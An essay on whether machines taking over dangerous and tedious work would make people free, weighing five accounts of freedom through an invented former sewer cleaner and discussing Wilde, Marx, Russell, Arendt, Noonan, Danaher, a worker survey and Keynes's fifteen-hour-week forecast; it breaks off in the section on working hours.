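# Would humans be free if machines did the dangerous and tedious work?

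## What the question asks, and what freedom can mean

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines. Philosophers and economists have argued for well over a century about how it would affect human freedom. The hope is that machines could take over dangerous, dirty or dull work, leaving people with the time and strength to live as they choose. The fear is that people who hand over their work will eventually hand over their decisions too, and will live, perhaps comfortably, under arrangements they no longer control. Artificial intelligence (AI), meaning software that does things which used to require human thought, has strengthened both the hope and the fear because it can plan and advise as well as carry out instructions.

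Whether people would be free if machines did the dangerous and tedious work depends partly on what the machines do and partly on what "free" means. Political philosophers have developed several accounts of freedom, and five are relevant here. The same person in the same circumstances can be free under one account but not under another.

### Tasks and decisions

The question conflates the claim that machines relieve people of work with the claim that machines come to decide what is to be done. Either can be true without the other.

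Suppose a city buys robots that crawl through its sewers and clear blockages. The city's engineers choose which pipes need clearing and how much to spend, and they can recall the robots at any time. Nobody has to go underground any more, and the engineers still make the same decisions as before. Now suppose the city keeps its human cleaners and buys scheduling software instead. The cleaners do the same work as before, but the software decides which manhole they go to, the order of the jobs and the length of the breaks, and their supervisor cannot change the schedule.

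When people delegate a task to a machine, they still set the aim, but when they delegate a decision, they let the machine choose what to do. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) draws a similar distinction in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, where he suggests that AI might serve as an executive, finding efficient ways to achieve what people want, while people remain the legislature. Sparrow accepts that AI can often be a tool of this kind, but he doubts that the arrangement would protect anyone's freedom once a machine had become too powerful to restrain.

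The line between doing a task and making a decision is blurred in practice. Every task involves small decisions, such as which way to go around an obstruction, and a vague aim leaves most of the decisions to whatever carries it out. "Clear the pipe under Mill Street" leaves little to decide, while "Keep the city healthy" leaves open whether to clear pipes, shut a market or confine people to their homes. Decisions can also pass to the robots without anyone choosing this. If the engineers stop reading the robots' lists of proposed repairs and approve every one, the robots in effect decide what to repair, even though the engineers still have formal authority.

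### A woman who used to clean sewers

Applying the five accounts to the same invented case makes them easier to compare. A woman spent twenty years cleaning sewers by hand. Machines now do the job, and she no longer has to work. An automated system houses her, feeds her and plans each of her days. It is reliable and has never refused a request, but if it did refuse one, or planned something she did not want, she could not overrule it.

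The description leaves out who owns the system, whether she may ignore the day's plan, how the system arrives at that plan, and how it would respond to a request she has never thought of making. The verdicts depend on these facts.

### Negative freedom

Negative freedom is not being prevented by others from doing what one might choose to do. The standard statement is the Oxford lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), in which the philosopher Isaiah Berlin tied it to the size of the area in which a person can act without interference from other people. Only human beings can take this freedom away, so someone who cannot jump ten feet into the air, or cannot read because he is blind, lacks an ability but is no less free. Berlin also held that negative freedom concerns how far control extends and has no necessary connection with who exercises it, so a liberal-minded despot who leaves his subjects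 plenty of room may allow them more of it than a meddling democracy would.

The former sewer cleaner therefore looks free, perhaps freer than most people, because nobody stands in her way. On this view, her inability to overrule the system doesn't make her less free, just as lacking a vote doesn't make the despot's subjects less free.

Her record of granted requests is weaker evidence than it seems, however. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2024) contrasts Berlin with Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, for whom a hindrance removes freedom only when it blocks what a person actually wants to do. By Hobbes's standard, a woman who always gets what she asks for has no complaint. Berlin replied that a prisoner could then free himself by learning to enjoy prison. He therefore counted every option, including those a person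 never tries to take. If the system's owners have set it to refuse any request to move to another city, the woman is already less free, even if she has never asked to move.

The daily plan raises the same issue. She loses no freedom if she can ignore it, but she does if people have arranged things so that she must follow it, even if they mean well. Berlin thought it wrong to leave someone only one option, however good that option was.

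Berlin counts only human interference as a restriction on freedom, so a critic who says a machine's refusal makes someone unfree has to trace that refusal to people. He includes people who frustrate someone's wishes indirectly or unintentionally, so the machine's designers and owners would count. A refusal that nobody's conduct explained would be closer to an inability, such as lameness, than to coercion.

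### Positive freedom

Positive freedom is governing oneself, so that one's life follows from one's own judgement. Berlin described it as the wish to be a doer, "deciding, not being decided for", and tied it to the question of who or what controls a person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty*, a useful way to distinguish it from negative freedom is that negative freedom concerns factors external to a person, while positive freedom concerns factors internal to her.

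The former sewer cleaner seems to have little positive freedom, because a system plans her days, even though she may enjoy them. But this depends on where the plan comes from. Suppose she told the system that she wanted to learn the cello and see her sister every week, it arranged the lessons and trains, and she changes the instructions when she tires of the cello. Then she has delegated a task, as she might to a secretary, and still governs her own life. If the system instead works out from her past behaviour what would suit her, and she goes along with it, the system is making the decision. Positive freedom also depends on internal factors. After ten years of this, she might no longer be able to form a plan of her own, and she would have lost positive freedom even though the system had not changed.

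Berlin's idea of positive freedom also includes the wish to take part, with others, in the process that controls one's life. A vote on how the system runs would give her some positive freedom, even though she could not overrule the system alone.

Berlin distrusted positive freedom, and his reason is relevant to any machine used to judge what is good for people. The idea of self-mastery divides a person into a self that rules and a self that obeys. A theorist may identify the ruling self with reason, and then with something larger than the individual, such as a class or a state. Whoever speaks for that class or state can then overrule what people actually want and call the result their freedom. Berlin accepted that coercing someone for her own good may sometimes benefit her, but he rejected the claim that she has therefore really willed it and is not being coerced. In the example, a person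 making this claim would say that the system's plan is her own will because she would choose it if she were wiser. That would change the description of her situation but not the situation itself. Berlin admitted that theorists could misuse negative freedom in the same way, but he thought that positive freedom had proved easier to misuse.

### Non-domination

Roman writers held that a slave with a gentle master was still unfree. Pettit builds on their thought, in what philosophers call the republican account of freedom. Non-domination is not being subject to a power that could interfere in one's choices without one's control, whether or not it does. His definition of domination, first published in 1997 and quoted by Sparrow, has three conditions. One party dominates another to the extent that

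1. it is able to interfere with the other,
2. it can do so arbitrarily, and
3. the interference would fall on particular choices that are otherwise open to the other.

Power is arbitrary when the people subject to it cannot check it or force it to serve their interests as they see them, even if it is neither random nor cruel.

Pettit explains how he differs from Berlin by adding a doorkeeper to Berlin's image of doors. Even if all the doors are open, the doorkeeper could shut any of them at will, so a person can walk through only because the doorkeeper lets her. Pettit calls this standby control. His modern examples are a husband with legal or cultural powers that his wife lacks, and an employer who can dismiss a worker at will.

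All three conditions seem to hold for the former sewer cleaner. The system could withhold the flat or the meals, and nothing forces it to act on her view of her interests. She could otherwise choose where to live and how to spend a Tuesday. On this account she is unfree, even though the system has never interfered with her. Its reliability does not help, because her choices still depend on the system continuing to allow them. Her old job may have been no better. If her employer could sack her at will, she was dominated there too, until machines took over the work.

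Some defenders of negative freedom think they can explain such cases without a new concept. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer argue that the slave of a gentle master has less negative freedom than he appears to have, because the master would interfere if the slave stopped being deferential. On their view, much depends on whether the former sewer cleaner has to please the system, while on Pettit's view this makes no difference.

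Pettit's verdict would change if people affected by a decision could challenge it and have it changed. In the passages that Sparrow quotes, this contestability is what stops an exercise of power from being arbitrary. An appeal board that could reverse the system's decisions would provide it, but a complaints form that nobody acts on would not. Such a remedy restricts somebody else. emptywheel's *Freedom and Equality* (2019), a blog post on Pettit and the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, points out that the state has to interfere to protect workers, wives or children, and that employers and husbands will describe this as an attack on their own freedom. The system's owners could make the same complaint about the appeal board.

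Her freedom also depends on whether she can refuse what the system provides. Pettit holds that an offer a person can refuse adds to her options, while one she cannot refuse reduces her freedom as a penalty would. A compulsory breakfast, for example, slightly reduces her freedom even if she likes it.

The hardest question for this account is whether the system is an agent. Pettit holds that only an agent, either an individual or a corporate body, can dominate someone. Impersonal facts such as poverty or illness can limit what a person is able to do and expose her to other people's power, but on his view they do not dominate her by themselves. If the system is closer to a tool than an agent, any domination must come from whoever controls it, such as a company or ministry that could reprogram it. If nobody could, and the system had no will of its own, her dependence on it would resemble a farmer's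 dependence on rain.

*Does a Mugger Dominate?* objects to the definition itself. A mugger briefly has the capacity to interfere with a passer-by as he pleases. If that capacity is enough for domination, then domination is everywhere and the concept no longer identifies the social condition it was meant to describe. If only an actual attack is enough, the account becomes one about interference again. Pettit responds by treating domination as a matter of degree and by distinguishing power that comes from a lucky opportunity from power that rests on a lasting imbalance, as the system's power over the former sewer cleaner does.

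Pettit offers a rough standard, the eyeball test, for whether a person is free overall, as opposed to free in a single choice. People are free when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference arising from a difference in power. Because only good reasons count, the result depends on whether a person's rights are secure, not on how timid or defiant she is.

### Personal autonomy

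Joseph Raz, a legal and political philosopher, based his theory of political freedom on personal autonomy, the ideal of being the author of one's own life. Burra (2016), in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty*, reconstructs the theory from Raz's book *The Morality of Freedom*. Raz used "autonomy" for both an achievement, a life that someone has partly made through successive decisions, and the capacity to live such a life. The capacity requires appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Penner, in *Taking Raz Seriously*, writes that the first condition concerns the person, the second her context, and the third her relation to others.

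The mental abilities are ordinary ones: competent reasoning, the ability to plan and a degree of self-awareness. The former sewer cleaner presumably has them. If a system plans every day for her, she has little occasion to use them, and whether she would lose them without use is an empirical question.

Raz gave most of his attention to the options, which must include choices with long and pervasive consequences, such as a career or one's friends, as well as trivial ones. He imagined a Man in the Pit, who can choose only among trivial things, and a Hounded Woman, who can think only about how to stay alive. Neither is autonomous. If cleaning sewers was the only way the woman in the example could eat, her old life was partly like the Hounded Woman's, and the system has ended that. But if she now has only lunch and the evening's film to decide, it may have made her life more like that of the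 Man in the Pit. Raz also thought the options should be varied enough for a person to exercise, over a lifetime, the capacities that human beings have an inborn drive to use, including moving about, imagining things and occupying the mind.

Some options exist only because a society maintains them. Burra explains that anyone can draw buildings, but being an architect requires a profession that others recognise. If machines designed all the buildings and the profession disappeared, people could still draw buildings all day, with all the materials they wanted, but they could no longer be architects.

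Raz's condition of independence rules out manipulation, which invades a person's autonomy without reducing the number of her options. A system that granted her every request would fail this condition if it also shaped what she came to request.

So on Raz's account, the example does not give enough detail to settle whether she is autonomous. We would need to know whether she can still make choices that shape her life, and whether anyone is steering her wants. Even if every condition held, she would have only the capacity for autonomy. If she let the system run her life out of habit, she would not be living autonomously, and Raz valued the capacity for the sake of its exercise.

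Raz also thought that autonomy has value only in the pursuit of good ends. On this view, a system that took away only a person's chance to be cruel to animals would deprive her of nothing important. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* calls that claim too strong.

### Real freedom

Real freedom is having the means as well as the permission to do what one might want to do. No law stops a poor person from travelling round the world, but someone who can't afford the trip lacks the real freedom to take it. The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs popularized the term in the 1990s, and Pettit cites him for the contrast between real and merely formal freedom. In the economist Amartya Sen's closely related idea of capabilities, how well placed people are depends on what they are actually able to do and be.

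Berlin accepted this line of thought only in part. In his view, a man too poor to buy bread is unfree only if other people's arrangements keep him poor. Calling poverty unfreedom therefore means accepting a theory about its causes. Pettit includes means in his account for a different reason. He holds that a person who is unable to take an option cannot yet be called free or unfree in that choice, so a state that cares about freedom must also see to people's health, resources and information.

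This is the account on which the former sewer cleaner has gained most. She once had a wage and her evenings, and now she has a home, food, all her time and whatever she asks for. Her inability to overrule the system matters only so far as it limits what she can get and do. But the word "might" also includes wishes she could come to have, and her means may not cover those. If she keeps the flat and the meals only while she stays in one building, or if the system can supply a cello but not what she needs to start a business, her real freedom is much smaller than her comfort suggests. It would be greater if she had means she could take with her and spend as she chose.

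### Freedom and wellbeing

The woman in the example may well be happy, but her happiness does not determine whether she is free on any of the five accounts. Pettit says that when people talk about freedom, they ordinarily assume it is different from happiness. Berlin wrote that someone may rightly give up some liberty for happiness or justice, but she has still lost that liberty, and what she gains is not another kind of freedom.

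A person can have freedom without well-being, or well-being without freedom. Berlin's prisoner grows fond of his prison, and the slave of a gentle master may have a pleasant life. A woman with money, many options and no one in power over her may still be lonely, or may choose badly and regret it. Distinguishing freedom from well-being does not mean that freedom matters more. Berlin allowed that an Egyptian peasant needs clothes and medicine before, and more than, personal liberty. A person who has just stopped working in sewers might reasonably say that safety mattered more to her than the power to overrule any decision.

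Freedom and wellbeing are not completely separate. Arvanitis (2017) treats being the author of one's own life as a significant component of wellbeing. If that is right, people who lose control of their lives will often be worse off, and some will say so. Low wellbeing can then be a sign of lost freedom, but an unreliable one, because people adapt to losing control and because illness, grief and boredom also lower wellbeing.

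This limits what evidence about life without work can prove. Wellbeing is comparatively easy to study, because researchers can ask people how satisfied they are or screen them for depression. But even if people without jobs are content, someone might still be able to cut off their income at will, and we wouldn't know what would happen if they asked for something unusual. If they are miserable, they have lost something they needed, perhaps company or a reason to get up in the morning. To learn whether they are free, researchers would have to ask them what they can refuse and whom they can overrule.

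## Oscar Wilde's proposal that machines should do all dull work

In 1891 the Irish playwright Oscar Wilde published an essay, "The Soul of Man under Socialism", which later came out as a short book. In *The Soul of Man*, Wilde (1900) described sweeping a slushy street crossing for eight hours in an east wind. He could not see how anyone would do this with dignity, and he thought it would be appalling to do it with joy. He wanted machines to do this job, and also to mine coal, stoke steamships, take over sanitation and run messages on wet days.

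Wilde was an unusual socialist. He wanted to abolish private property because he expected this to let everyone develop a character and talents of their own, as only a few people with private incomes could do in his day. Machines would supply the free time. He made the argument in passing, among remarks on charity, crime and the theatre, but it comes down to five premises:

1. Dull, dirty and distressing labour uses up the time of the people who do it, and it injures their minds.
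2. Somebody or something has to do this labour, because culture and thought are almost impossible without it.
3. Machines can do it.
4. If everyone owns the machines, everyone shares in what they produce, and nobody has to do such labour in order to eat.
5. People with enough to live on and time to spare will think, make beautiful things and enjoy the world.

If all five hold, common ownership of the machines would leave people free to live as they choose. Wilde complained of a "Tyranny of want" that forces the poor into uncongenial work, and ending it would give them real freedom. He also wanted people to have thoughts and standards of their own, which is closer to positive freedom. Even Berlin could call such poverty a loss of liberty, since Wilde blamed it on other people's arrangements. When one man owns a machine that does the work of five hundred, Wilde wrote, the five hundred lose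 their jobs, go hungry and start to steal, while the owner keeps everything the machine produces. He blamed this on the property system rather than the machine.

### Aristotle's self-moving tools

Wilde thought the Greeks were right that civilisation needs slaves. But he considered human slavery wrong, insecure and demoralising, so he proposed enslaving machines instead. His proposal assumes that machines have no interests we could harm.

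Aristotle had already imagined such machines in the fourth century BC. In *Politics*, he divided a household's instruments into lifeless and living ones, and counted slaves among the living. If a shuttle could weave and a plectrum could play the lyre without a hand to guide them, he wrote, master craftsmen would not need servants and masters would not need slaves. Since tools could not do this, the example helped him explain what slaves were for.

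Aristotle did not expect such tools to free the slaves of his day. He held that some people are slaves by nature and are better off under a master, so a self-moving shuttle would have removed the master's need for them without giving them any claim to leisure. He described leisure as belonging to masters rich enough to employ stewards, who managed the household while the masters took up philosophy or politics. Wilde kept this idea of the good life but wanted everyone to live as the masters did.

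Aristotle's imaginary tools work by "obeying or anticipating the will of others", which are different things. A weaver who tells a loom to make a blue cloak has delegated a task. If the loom has to predict what she wants before she asks, then the more it predicts, the closer she comes to delegating a decision. All the jobs on Wilde's list only require obeying instructions. Stoking a steamship, for example, doesn't involve deciding where it should go.

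### Marx and Russell on the working day

Karl Marx, writing a generation before Wilde, was more cautious about how much work machines could remove. In *Capital Vol. III*, published in 1894, after his death, he separated a realm of necessity from a realm of freedom. The realm of necessity is the production people must keep up to live, and Marx thought every form of society would have one. Better technology makes this production easier, but people's wants grow too, so the realm of necessity expands along with the capacity to meet them. The realm of freedom lies beyond it and consists of developing human powers for their own sake. Marx thought its basic prerequisite was a shorter working day.

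Marx also described a freedom that people can have while they work. They can control production together, instead of being ruled by it as if by a blind force of nature, and can work with as little effort as possible in conditions worthy of human beings. Wilde said little about this. He expected machines to do all the necessary and unpleasant work while people amused themselves, much as trees grow while a country gentleman sleeps. If Marx was right that some necessary work always remains, a person's freedom also depends on who controls that work and under what conditions it is done.

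The English philosopher Bertrand Russell's *In Praise Of Idleness* (1932) proposed that people do the remaining work in four hours a day, which would entitle them to necessities and elementary comforts. Russell gave the example of a pin factory whose workers make all the pins the world needs in eight hours a day, until someone invents a way for them to make twice as many. Pins are already so cheap that hardly anyone will buy more. In a sensible world, Russell wrote, the workers would go home after four hours. In the actual world they keep working eight, some employers go bankrupt, and half the workers lose their jobs. The total amount of leisure is the same, but half the workers have all of it while the other half are still overworked.

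Russell's evidence that four hours' work a day would be enough came from the First World War. He claimed that unskilled wage-earners in the Allied countries were physically better off during the war than before or since, even though soldiers, munitions workers and many officials had been taken out of productive work. If that is true, a fraction of the workforce could supply everyone's needs. It does not show that these workers could have done so in half the hours, or that people would have settled for the same standard of living afterwards. Russell suggested, writing about Soviet Russia, that a popular vote could decide at each stage between more leisure and more goods. Whether hours fell as machines improved is a separate, empirical question.

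Unlike Wilde, Russell accepted a limited duty to work. Everyone consumes what other people's labour has produced, so he thought it unjust to consume more than one produces. He defined work, half jokingly, as moving matter about near the earth's surface or telling other people to do so, and he thought the first kind unpleasant and badly paid. *Russell's Defence of Idleness* mentions a complaint that this is too simple, since an oboist, a spy or a television presenter does not seem to be moving matter about. The complaint matters when applying Russell's case today, because his argument is most convincing about jobs that involve moving matter, and many jobs now consist of something else.

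### Who controls the machines

Wilde saw the danger in his fourth premise. He warned that people would be worse off than before if governments gained economic as well as political power. His solution was a State that does not govern, a voluntary association that would organise labour and make and distribute necessary goods, while individuals would make beautiful things.

Wilde's proposal relies heavily on the word "voluntary", but a body that makes and distributes everyone's necessities can withhold them, and someone who resigns from it still has to eat. By Pettit's standard, however generous the body is, its members are free from domination only if they can check its decisions and have them changed. Common ownership does not guarantee that, since a person can own an equal share of a coal-mining machine and have no say in who gets the coal. Marx's common control and Russell's popular vote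 come closer to meeting this standard, although a vote would also have to protect those who lost it.

The former sewer cleaner's comfortable life would have worried Wilde, because he distrusted kind rulers. He wrote that cruel authority at least provokes revolt, while authority that hands out prizes leaves people in coarse comfort, like petted animals, thinking other people's thoughts without realising it. He also said that charity usually comes with an attempt to tyrannise over the private lives of the poor.

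Some later writers leave ownership aside to concentrate on the fifth premise. John Danaher, an Irish academic who writes on the philosophy of technology, does so in *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?* (2016). He distinguishes the question of how society should share the gains from automated labour from that of what people would do with their lives, and addresses only the second. This is reasonable for an article, but the answers affect each other. A person whose income depends on someone else's continuing goodwill may choose to spend her time in ways that are safe and likely to please them.

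### From free time to thought

As evidence for his fifth premise, Wilde named Byron, Shelley, Browning, Victor Hugo and Baudelaire, writers with private means who never did a day's work for hire and were able to realise their personalities more or less completely. Because he listed only successes, his evidence doesn't show how often leisure leads to poetry. Wilde conceded that people with property did not, as a rule, develop a fine type of individuality. He blamed the duties and anxieties of owning things, and expected people to do better once nobody owned much.

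His first premise also makes his fifth harder to defend. He believed that degrading work and poverty damage people's minds so badly that they may not recognise their own suffering. If so, the first people freed from such work by machines would be among those least prepared to use their freedom. They might recover, or their children might grow up without the damage, but Wilde needed to explain how this would happen.

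The German-American political theorist Hannah Arendt thought that the damage went beyond individual workers. In *The Human Condition*, Arendt (1958) distinguished labour, work and action. Labour keeps the body alive, and its products are soon used up. Work builds lasting things, such as houses and tables. Action is starting something new among people who differ from one another, and it is the central activity of politics. In her introduction to the book, Margaret Canovan explains Arendt's view that modern societies have come to treat every occupation as a way of making a living. In a passage reproduced in the online bibliography For Work / Against Work, Arendt wrote that even presidents and kings think of their offices as jobs, and that only a few solitary intellectuals do otherwise. Automation therefore threatens to produce "a society of laborers without labor", people who have lost the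 only activity left to them, and Arendt could imagine nothing worse.

Arendt admired the citizens of ancient Greece, whose political life depended on their release from toil, and she did not object to that release in itself. But she argued that the Greeks who escaped toil had a public life they considered higher than labour, while modern labourers may have only consumption. She thought Marx was wrong to expect that the development of production could lead through revolution to a realm of freedom.

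This is a strong objection to the claim that free time is enough, but it does not show that people should keep labouring. According to Canovan, one of Arendt's purposes was to remind readers that people can still act, even in unlikely circumstances. Arendt followed the citizens' councils of the 1956 Hungarian uprising with enthusiasm. If people still have that capacity, institutions that gave them something to decide together might revive it, and machines could in principle leave them more time for such decisions.

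Russell gave a less gloomy version of the same worry. He admitted that a man who has worked long hours all his life will be bored if he suddenly becomes idle. He thought city people's pleasures, such as watching films and football, had become mostly passive because work took up their active energies. He also thought a cult of efficiency had inhibited an older capacity for play. He wanted education to go further and to give people tastes that would help them use leisure intelligently. His example was the peasant dance, as he did not mainly mean highbrow tastes.

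Part of the disagreement between Russell and Arendt is about why people waste free time. Shorter hours and better schools should help if the reason is that people are tired and unused to leisure. But if the reason is that their society recognises no activity except earning and spending, its schools will probably teach the same outlook, and people may need a different kind of public life before leisure does them much good.

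### The need to be needed

Wilde, Marx and Russell all treat work that people have to do as the opposite of freedom, although Marx allows for some freedom within it. The Canadian philosopher Jeff Noonan (2019) objects in *The problem with "post-work"* that necessity is not always opposed to freedom. He argues that people are social animals who need others to need them, and that labour has been their main way of meeting that need. He uses "labour" to mean work that people do for one another, including giving birth, caring for children, growing food and building things. If nobody had to do any one thing rather than another, he argues, people would rapidly lose the ability to care about anything.

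Noonan thinks a carpenter's work matters partly because somebody needs the table. Wilde held almost the opposite view. He opens his essay by recommending socialism because it would relieve people of the "sordid necessity of living for others", and he also held that an artist who tries to supply what other people want stops being an artist.

Noonan's objection concerns meaning and happiness more than freedom. He accepts that a basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, would be a tremendous step towards greater freedom if it reduced people's reliance on wages. But he doubts that a life without any need for labour would be happy. Someone could agree with all of this and still think that the end of necessary work would make people freer.

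Noonan's examples also suggest that he and Wilde disagree less than they seem to. He asks whether people want robots to nurse them, whether they would be better off never digging the earth with their hands, and whether they would be happier without any need for architects or painters. He does not ask the same about cleaning sewers. Wilde wanted machines to take only tedious or distressing work, and he had nothing against service that people choose. He praised Father Damien, the missionary who went to live among people with leprosy, for realising what was best in himself. Noonan likewise says that hard work is no curse if people can choose it freely, it does some good to others and it does not fill every waking moment.

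Their remaining disagreement is over whether the choice is enough. Suppose a machine can nurse a patient as well as a person can, and a volunteer nurses him anyway. She has chosen her work and he may be glad of her company, but he would recover without her. Noonan can reply that she is needed only in a diminished way. That is plausible for medical skill but less so for affection, since a machine that changes dressings does not obviously replace a sister or a friend. Noonan's reply also applies to whole professions, such as Raz's architects, whom a society might stop recognising once nobody needed them.

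Danaher's position lies between Wilde's and Noonan's. Danaher (2019), in *Automation and Utopia*, argues that work is bad for most people most of the time, in ways that they do not always appreciate, and that society should hasten its end. He even says that people should hate their jobs if they currently enjoy them. On his view, then, labourers without labour have lost something that was harming them. But he thinks automation becomes dangerous when it spreads to the rest of life, and he lists five threats. Machines can

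- block human achievement,
- make the world harder to understand,
- monopolise attention,
- manipulate and dominate people, and
- turn them into "moral patients", who receive wellbeing passively and change nothing themselves.

The last of these is close to what Noonan fears. An essay on the website of IEET, a technology think tank, gives the example of science, where algorithms weaken the link between a scientist and a discovery as they grow too complex for individual scientists to understand or control. According to the essay, people might still be able to pursue beauty, which would save half of Wilde's scheme. Wilde's view of art also helps to defend the scheme. He thought that a work of art gets its beauty from its maker's temperament and that the artist makes it for his own pleasure, which he would not lose if a machine could also paint well.

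Danaher suggests that people could either merge with machines to keep up with them or spend much of their lives in virtual worlds. He prefers virtual worlds, and thinks merging may be impractical and risky. In *Building a Postwork Utopia* (2017), he had already suggested making games central to the good life after work. Games offer difficulty, skill and achievement even though nothing outside them depends on the result. People can do without Noonan's necessity if that is enough for a meaningful life. But if a meaningful life requires making a difference to someone who would otherwise go without, a game offers this only to the extent that the other players need an opponent.

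Neither the games nor the virtual worlds deal with domination, which Danaher lists among the threats. Somebody has to maintain the machines that a virtual world runs on, and whoever can switch it off without answering to its inhabitants dominates them. Danaher's claim that people misjudge their own jobs may be true, and making it coerces nobody. But a government that abolished jobs on that ground, against the wishes of the people who held them, would be acting like the rulers Berlin criticised for claiming to know a person's real will.

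### Which tasks workers want to hand over

Wilde, Noonan and Danaher all make claims about what work is like for workers, and researchers have begun to ask workers themselves. For *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (2026), Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues recruited 202 workers in the United States and collected 620 ratings of 171 tasks. Each worker rated up to ten tasks they knew well from their own occupation.

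The researchers first measured how pointless each task seemed to the worker by combining answers about five statements into a single score. They based the statements on the anthropologist David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs", jobs that seem pointless even to the people who hold them. One statement was that nothing important would change if the worker stopped doing the task, and another was that the worker did it only for the sake of bureaucracy or appearances. The researchers then asked the worker to rate, from one to five, how much they would want an AI to do the task if it could do all of it.

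Workers wanted to hand over the tasks they found pointless. Their desire for automation rose by 0.39 points on average for each standard deviation increase in a task's pointlessness score (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.48). They also thought that more pointless tasks needed less human involvement, by about 0.22 points per standard deviation.

These results give Wilde some support, and they suggest that people don't simply love or hate their jobs. One nurse found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful but saw less meaning in recording patients' vital signs. She might gladly give up recording vital signs but resist losing the diagnostic work.

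The study does not cover most of the work Wilde had in mind, however. Ghia and colleagues chose tasks that people do mainly on computers, which excludes cleaning sewers, mining coal and sweeping wet crossings. The five statements also measure mostly whether a task is useful, and tedious work such as sweeping a crossing can be useful, although the tasks with high scores did tend to be routine and repetitive. Each worker both rated a task's pointlessness and reported whether they wanted it automated, so a general dislike of the task could have influenced both answers. The automation question also didn't specify who would receive the worker's wages afterwards, which for Wilde decided whether a machine was a blessing or a disaster.

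His second premise is also doubtful here. If a task is pointless, nobody has to do it, and the simplest solution is to stop. Russell thought that much of what industry produced was unwanted. But workers may be wrong about which tasks are pointless. Ghia and colleagues warn that a task which feels meaningless may still meet an organisation's need for compliance or accountability, so they do not recommend abolishing such tasks.

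Even if workers are good judges of which tasks they would like to lose, employers may automate others. Ghia and colleagues cite research by Ranjit and others, who asked workers about tasks that are highly exposed to AI, roughly those it could do or speed up. Workers often associated these tasks with creativity, agency and positive feelings. An exposed task has not necessarily been automated, and may never be, but the finding suggests that AI is good at some of the work that people value. An employer who wants to cut costs has no particular reason to begin with the tasks that employees hate. Wilde's third premise, that machines can do the dull work, does not rule out their doing the interesting work too.

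Many workers may prefer sharing a task with AI to doing it alone or losing it. In 2025, Shao and colleagues developed the Human Agency Scale to measure how much human involvement people want when AI assists with their work, and Ghia's team adapted its two questions about automation from that research. A teacher might want an AI to draft a lesson plan but still want to decide what the lesson is for. Wilde assumed people would keep such decisions when they delegated tasks.

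Handing an AI some of the tasks that workers found pointless, such as "Process loan applications," also means letting it make decisions about other people. When workers imagined an AI taking over such tasks, they wanted it to be fast, decisive and rule-following, and cared less about whether it could explain itself. That preference is understandable in a bored loan officer, but an applicant refused by the AI has more need of an explanation, because she can hardly challenge the refusal without one.

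## Keynes's forecast of a fifteen-hour week

Wilde and Russell assumed that labour saved by machines could become free time. The English economist John Maynard Keynes turned that assumption into a forecast in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He predicted that within a hundred years people in the richer countries would be four to eight times better off, and suggested that they might work three hours a day. The hundred years are almost up, and output has grown roughly as he predicted, but people still work far longer hours than he suggested.

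### What Keynes assumed

Keynes was writing as the Depression set in, and he wanted his readers to look past it. He blamed part of the unemployment on people finding ways to save labour faster than they found new uses for it. He called this "technological unemployment" and thought it would pass. Technical efficiency was improving by more than 1% a year, and capital growing at 2% a year would multiply about seven times in a century. He thought farming, mining and manufacturing might need only a quarter of the usual human effort within his lifetime.

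Keynes also assumed that there would be no important wars and no important increase in population. A world war began nine years later, and the world's population has roughly quadrupled since. Output still grew about as he had forecast. In *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, the Harvard economist Benjamin Friedman (2015) calculated that output per person in the United States was on course to reach eight times its 1929 level.

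Keynes's prediction that greater wealth would lead to more leisure depended on a claim about what people want. He divided needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative ones, which they can satisfy only by rising above their neighbours. He conceded that relative needs might be insatiable, but he expected people to satisfy their absolute needs fairly soon and then prefer to spend their energies on something other than getting richer.

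Keynes based the fifteen hours on how much work people would need to be content, not on how much production would require. He thought people were so used to working that nearly everyone would need some, so he proposed sharing out whatever work was left, and guessed that three hours a day would be enough for most of them. He also dreaded how ordinary people would cope with so much leisure.

### The choice in numbers

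A simple calculation shows what Keynes's forecast would mean for workers' incomes. If output per hour grows by 2% a year, after a century it is about 7.2 times as high. Friedman puts the average full-time week in the United States in 1930 at 47 hours. If hourly pay keeps pace with output per hour, a worker's income after that century is the 1930 full-time income multiplied by 7.2 and by her weekly hours divided by 47.

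| Weekly hours | Income compared with 1930 |
|---|---|
| 47 | 7.2 times |
| 39 | 6.0 times |
| 25 | 3.9 times |
| 15 | 2.3 times |
| 6.5 | the same |

A worker who chose a fifteen-hour week would give up about two thirds of her potential income and still be more than twice as well off as a worker in 1930. But she could make that choice only if her hourly pay had risen as fast as output and an employer would hire her for fifteen hours at the full hourly rate.

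### Hours since the nineteenth century

Working hours have fallen sharply since the nineteenth century. Our World in Data (2024), drawing on research by the economic historians Michael Huberman and Chris Minns, reports that the average worker in today's wealthy countries used to work 2,700 to 3,500 hours a year and now works 1,300 to 1,800. In France, the average fell from 3,168 hours in 1870 to 1,443 in 2000. Sources differ by up to 200 hours for 2000, which matters when comparing similar countries but is small compared with these declines.

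Even so, no country in these figures has come close to Keynes's fifteen-hour week. With no weeks off, that would be 780 hours a year, and the French figure for 2000 is nearly twice that.

In the United States, the working week stopped shrinking in the 1970s. According to Friedman, the full-time week fell from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930, and the average week fell to just under 39 by 1970. In 2012 it was still 38.5. Keynes forecast a steeper fall than the earlier trend implied, since losing another 22 hours between 1930 and 2030 would have left a week of 25 hours. But hours did keep falling for forty years after his forecast, so any explanation of his error has to account for what changed in the 1970s.

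### Why the American week stopped shrinking

Perhaps people wanted more than Keynes expected. Marx had said that wants grow along with the capacity to meet them, and a household that wants to pay for central heating, a car and university will not settle for 2.3 times a 1930 income. Keynes's biographer Robert Skidelsky, in *Economic Possibilities for Ourselves*, disputes that wants are insatiable. He dates the race to consume to the late nineteenth century at the earliest, and he cites surveys in which people in most developed countries say they would prefer to work less and might even accept lower pay in return. People who say this may still refuse a real pay cut. But rising wants do not explain the timing either, because Americans' wants were already growing before 1970, while their hours fell.

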